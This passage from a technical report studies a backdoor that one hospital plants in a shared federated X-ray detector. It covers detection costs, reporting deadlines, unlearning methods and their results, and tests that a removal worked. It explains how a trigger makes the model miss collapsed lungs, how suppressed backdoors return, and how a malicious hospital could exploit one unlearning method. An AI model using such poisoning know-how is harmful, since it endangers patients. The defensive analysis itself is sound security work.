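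If the consortium's detector and an independent one disagreed on 2% of the 400,000 X-rays, radiologists would have 8,000 cases to check. At three minutes each, that is 400 hours a year, or 20 hours per hospital. Only about 36 of these cases, or about one in 220, would involve the backdoor, because the independent detector would itself miss four of the 40 triggered cases. A radiologist could easily dismiss such a case as an ordinary error, so someone has to look for features that the disputed cases share.

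Abtahi and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise suspicious patterns and giving them protected time to investigate. They claim that human judgment would reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, but they did not test this.

### How far the radiologist protects the patient

Radiologists can still see the collapsed lung on a triggered X-ray. If they find 90% of collapsed lungs when they read independently, and their errors are unrelated to the detector's, they would miss four of the 40 triggered cases a year on average. Without the backdoor, the detector and the radiologist would both miss the disease in 0.4 of those 40 patients. Independent reading therefore prevents most of the harm, but the backdoor still makes a missed diagnosis ten times as likely for these patients.

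The protection weakens if radiologists see the detector's answer first and trust it. If a negative answer reduced the share of cases they found to 70%, they would miss 12 of the 40. If the hospital let the detector clear X-rays without a radiologist, all 40 patients would go undiagnosed until something else revealed the problem. If the detector only decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first, diagnosis would be delayed, which can still be dangerous because a large pneumothorax can be an emergency.

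Having radiologists record their own reading before they see the detector's answer would protect patients and give the consortium an independent record of missed cases. It would also remove some of the time savings that make the detector attractive.

### Responding to a suspected backdoor

The consortium should first preserve the evidence, including every released model, the logs, the hospitals' file hashes and the X-rays that raised suspicion. Stored updates are especially useful. *FedRecover* (2022) describes how to rebuild a poisoned model from past models and updates, with little new training by the honest participants. It reports accurate, efficient recovery on four datasets, including from backdoor attacks.

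Storing past updates from 20 hospitals need not be prohibitively expensive, although *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (Cai and Zhang, 2026) argues that it often is for large medical models. A network with 26.8 million parameters, the size of the image-translation network mentioned earlier, takes about 107 MB at four bytes per parameter. Fifty rounds of updates from all 20 hospitals would take about 107 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive. Privacy is the greater difficulty, because stored updates can reveal scans. Under secure aggregation, each hospital would have to store its own updates.

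The hospitals must next decide whether to switch the detector off. The backdoored version still finds nearly 20 collapsed lungs a day across the federation, so two days without it would delay the reading of about as many urgent X-rays as the backdoor affects in a year. The hospitals should still stop using the compromised model, because the attacker could start marking more scans, but they should have a clean replacement ready to avoid this delay. They could return to a version from before the compromise and have radiologists immediately read any X-ray with the suspected trigger.

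Finding the responsible hospital is easier once the consortium has a triggered X-ray. The coordinator can apply each stored update separately to the shared model from that round and see which one most lowers the X-ray's pneumothorax score. Repeating this over many rounds would reduce the effect of chance. Unlike a general test for unusual updates, this test gives little reason to suspect the children's hospital, whose images do not carry the mark. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) introduces FLForensics, which it describes as the first method for this kind of tracing, and reports accurate results on several benchmark datasets, even against attackers who adapted to the method.

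If the coordinator has no individual updates, it can retrain the model several times, leaving out a different group of hospitals each time, as described earlier, and test each retrained model on the triggered X-ray. Either method identifies only the hospital, so investigators would still need H's access records to distinguish a malicious employee from an intruder.

The hospitals must also find the patients whom the detector missed. If the trigger is a particular pacemaker that appears on 0.5% of X-rays, they would have to re-read 2,000 images for each year of use, or about 100 hours of work at three minutes per image. If they do not know the trigger, they may have to re-read hundreds of thousands of X-rays that the detector marked as clear. Running a clean model on those images first would shorten the list but miss some patients too. Existing radiology reports would show which patients were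 correctly diagnosed anyway, and how long the diagnosis was delayed.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

The coordinator should tell all the member hospitals immediately, because each is using the same model. A backdoor can be both a device failure and a security breach, and the main legal deadlines for the two run separately.

| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | Manufacturer: a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if action is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health |
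| FDA device reporting | Hospital: a death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| FDA corrections and removals | Manufacturer: a repair or withdrawal that reduces a health risk | 10 working days after starting it |
| HIPAA | Hospital: a breach of unsecured patient data | 60 days after discovery |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Hospital: a substantial cyber incident | 72 hours |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) | Manufacturer: a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, or 2 for a serious public health threat |
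| GDPR | Hospital: a personal data breach that poses a risk to people | 72 hours |

The device rules can require a report even if no patient has been harmed. The FDA requires one for a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, and the European definition of a serious incident includes one that might have led to such harm. Neither duty requires proof that someone planted the backdoor deliberately.

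CIRCIA, the American Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, would also require a report to the cybersecurity agency CISA. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date and describes a covered incident as one that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or systems. Falsified labels affect integrity, so the attack on H could qualify if CISA considered it substantial.

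The proposed rule names hospitals as a covered category and requires organisations to keep incident records for two years, according to *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The American Hospital Association objects that the reporting requirements may conflict with the demands of running a hospital during an attack, according to Paubox's *CIRCIA is about to make healthcare incident response more time sensitive*. A backdoor discovered slowly might be less disruptive than ransomware, but the consortium would have to decide when a suspicious pattern was enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

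Unlawful alteration of personal data counts as a breach under GDPR, so the deadline for reporting breaches could apply even if the attacker never copied a scan out of the compromised hospital.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a separate incident report for medical devices only when the incident infringes fundamental rights, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm that analysed the European Commission's draft guidance. A backdoor that made the detector miss disease in one ethnic group might meet that condition. Under the draft, users' duty to inform the provider "immediately" means within 24 hours. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in ways that could affect the investigation. Keeping an exact copy of the system before any repair would help to meet that requirement. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting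 template* gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the postponement to August 2028 described earlier probably also applies to this duty.

### Ways to remove the backdoor

Retraining without H is the simplest repair. The other 19 hospitals start again from clean parameters, which takes two days in the running example. This removes every trigger that H taught the model, including undiscovered ones. However, it loses H's 4,750 correctly labelled X-rays and does not remove a backdoor that came from another hospital or from the starting network.

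Returning to an earlier version is faster, but that version has to predate the attack. If H poisoned several yearly updates, the previous release would still contain a weaker form of the backdoor. An older one might be clean but less accurate.

Federated unlearning tries to subtract one member's contribution without a full retraining. With 20 equally weighted hospitals, taking H out of the last average gives

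w_ref = (20·w − w_H)/19

where w is the shared model and w_H is H's own model from the last round. This isn't enough, because the other hospitals also began that round from a model that H had influenced. Projected gradient ascent (PGA) therefore starts from w_ref and adjusts the parameters to make more errors on H's data, while keeping them within a set distance of w_ref.

Cai and Zhang tested PGA and several other methods on medical images. One of five simulated hospitals planted a backdoor, and the researchers then tried to erase that hospital's contribution. FedRecovery subtracts a correction computed from the training history. FedEraser replays the training with stored updates, keeping their sizes but recalculating their directions. FedOSD is designed to erase the contribution without conflicting with the other hospitals' updates. The table gives results for OASIS, a set of images for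 classifying dementia.

| Method | Total time | Attack success after removal | After ten more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5,420 seconds | 30.32% | 30.32% |
| PGA | 2,850 seconds | 35.53% | 90.74% |
| FedRecovery | 1,280 seconds | 32.13% | 88.52% |
| FedEraser | 2,150 seconds | 25.47% | 25.59% |
| FedOSD | 1,180 seconds | 23.52% | 23.80% |
| AFU-IC (the new method) | 295 seconds | 28.24% | 28.25% |

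The retrained model never saw the trigger, so its 30.32% attack success rate reflects ordinary errors and is the baseline for the other methods. PGA and FedRecovery came close to it at first, but the backdoor returned when the remaining hospitals trained the models further. The two methods had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The same happened on two other medical datasets, where attack success rates after the extra training were 92.10% and 98.50% for PGA, and 96.57% and 72.88% for FedRecovery.

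*Federated Unlearning* (2022), which introduced projected gradient ascent (PGA) for unlearning, reported that the backdoor attack succeeded about as rarely after PGA as after retraining. It measured this after only one further round of training, which may have been too early to see the backdoor return.

AFU-IC looks fast and durable, but it is badly suited to cases where the hospital is malicious. It adds a step to PGA in which the server trains the model to give the same answer for an image and an altered version of it. Without that step, attack success was 90.47%. Cai and Zhang describe the two versions as clean and triggered images, so the server would apparently need to know the trigger or imitate it.

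The bigger problem is that the hospital being removed runs the first stage on its own computer, and the server adopts the result as the next shared model without averaging it with anyone else's. A malicious H could return a model with a new backdoor, and that model would get 100% of the weight instead of 5%. This procedure may be acceptable for an honest hospital that leaves, but not for expelling an attacker.

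The retrained model was a weak benchmark. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.10%, compared with 83.91% for AFU-IC, and had risen by ten percentage points during the last ten rounds. It probably needed more training, so the reported time savings are uncertain.

In *Lethe*, Chen and Shu (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on medical tasks. They report that, in a test on blood-cell images, backdoors did not return after removal. This appears to contradict Cai and Zhang, but the test covered only retraining and four unlearning methods, which did not include PGA or FedRecovery. The backdoor did not return after FedEraser in either study.

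Chen and Shu also found that some methods damaged the model. After PGA, accuracy on the remaining hospitals' blood-cell images was 17.7%, compared with 60.4% after retraining. FedEraser preserved accuracy but ran at 0.6 to 1.1 times the speed of retraining on four datasets, while the other methods compared were about 15 to 107 times as fast as retraining.

Fine-tuning on clean data is another option, but on its own it failed against the adaptive attacker described earlier. Once the consortium knows the trigger, it can add the mark to X-rays of collapsed lungs and train the model on them with the correct labels. This should be more effective, but it addresses only the known trigger, and H may have planted others.

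For this consortium, avoiding those uncertainties is worth two days of retraining. Unlearning would be more useful if retraining took months or if a hospital often had to remove individual patients' data.

### Showing that the removal worked

Ordinary accuracy does little to show that a backdoor is gone. Chen and Shu found that removing a hospital often barely changed performance on the medical task.

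The direct test is to add the trigger to X-rays of collapsed lungs and compare the repaired model with one trained without H. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) sets a suitable standard by requiring both that the trigger stop working and that the model identify triggered images correctly. If both models miss about 100 of 1,000 triggered cases, the trigger no longer has a measurable effect, and the repaired model's true miss rate is unlikely to exceed 12%. The testers should also vary the trigger's size, position and contrast, in case the repair works only for the exact version they used.

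They should repeat the test after at least ten more rounds of training with the honest hospitals, since ten rounds were enough to bring the backdoor back in Cai and Zhang's experiments. Those rounds should not include H's poisoned images, which could plant the backdoor even in a clean model. They should also measure sensitivity for each hospital and patient group in the same test, because removing H may have removed most of the examples of some rare condition.

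Chen and Shu use two further comparisons with a retrained model. They measure the difference between the two models' outputs, and they test whether an attacker can tell that a particular scan was in the training data. The second test matters if H's patients are entitled to have their data removed, but a model could pass it and still respond to the trigger.

All these comparisons need a model retrained without H. If the consortium has to train that model to prove that a faster repair worked, it could usually deploy the retrained model instead, after checking it and subject to the regulator's rules on updates.

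*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns that a service provider could fabricate the results of such tests or only appear to have removed the data. Someone other than the coordinator should therefore choose the test X-rays and run the comparison. Each hospital can then check that the model it receives has the same digital fingerprint as the one the testers approved.
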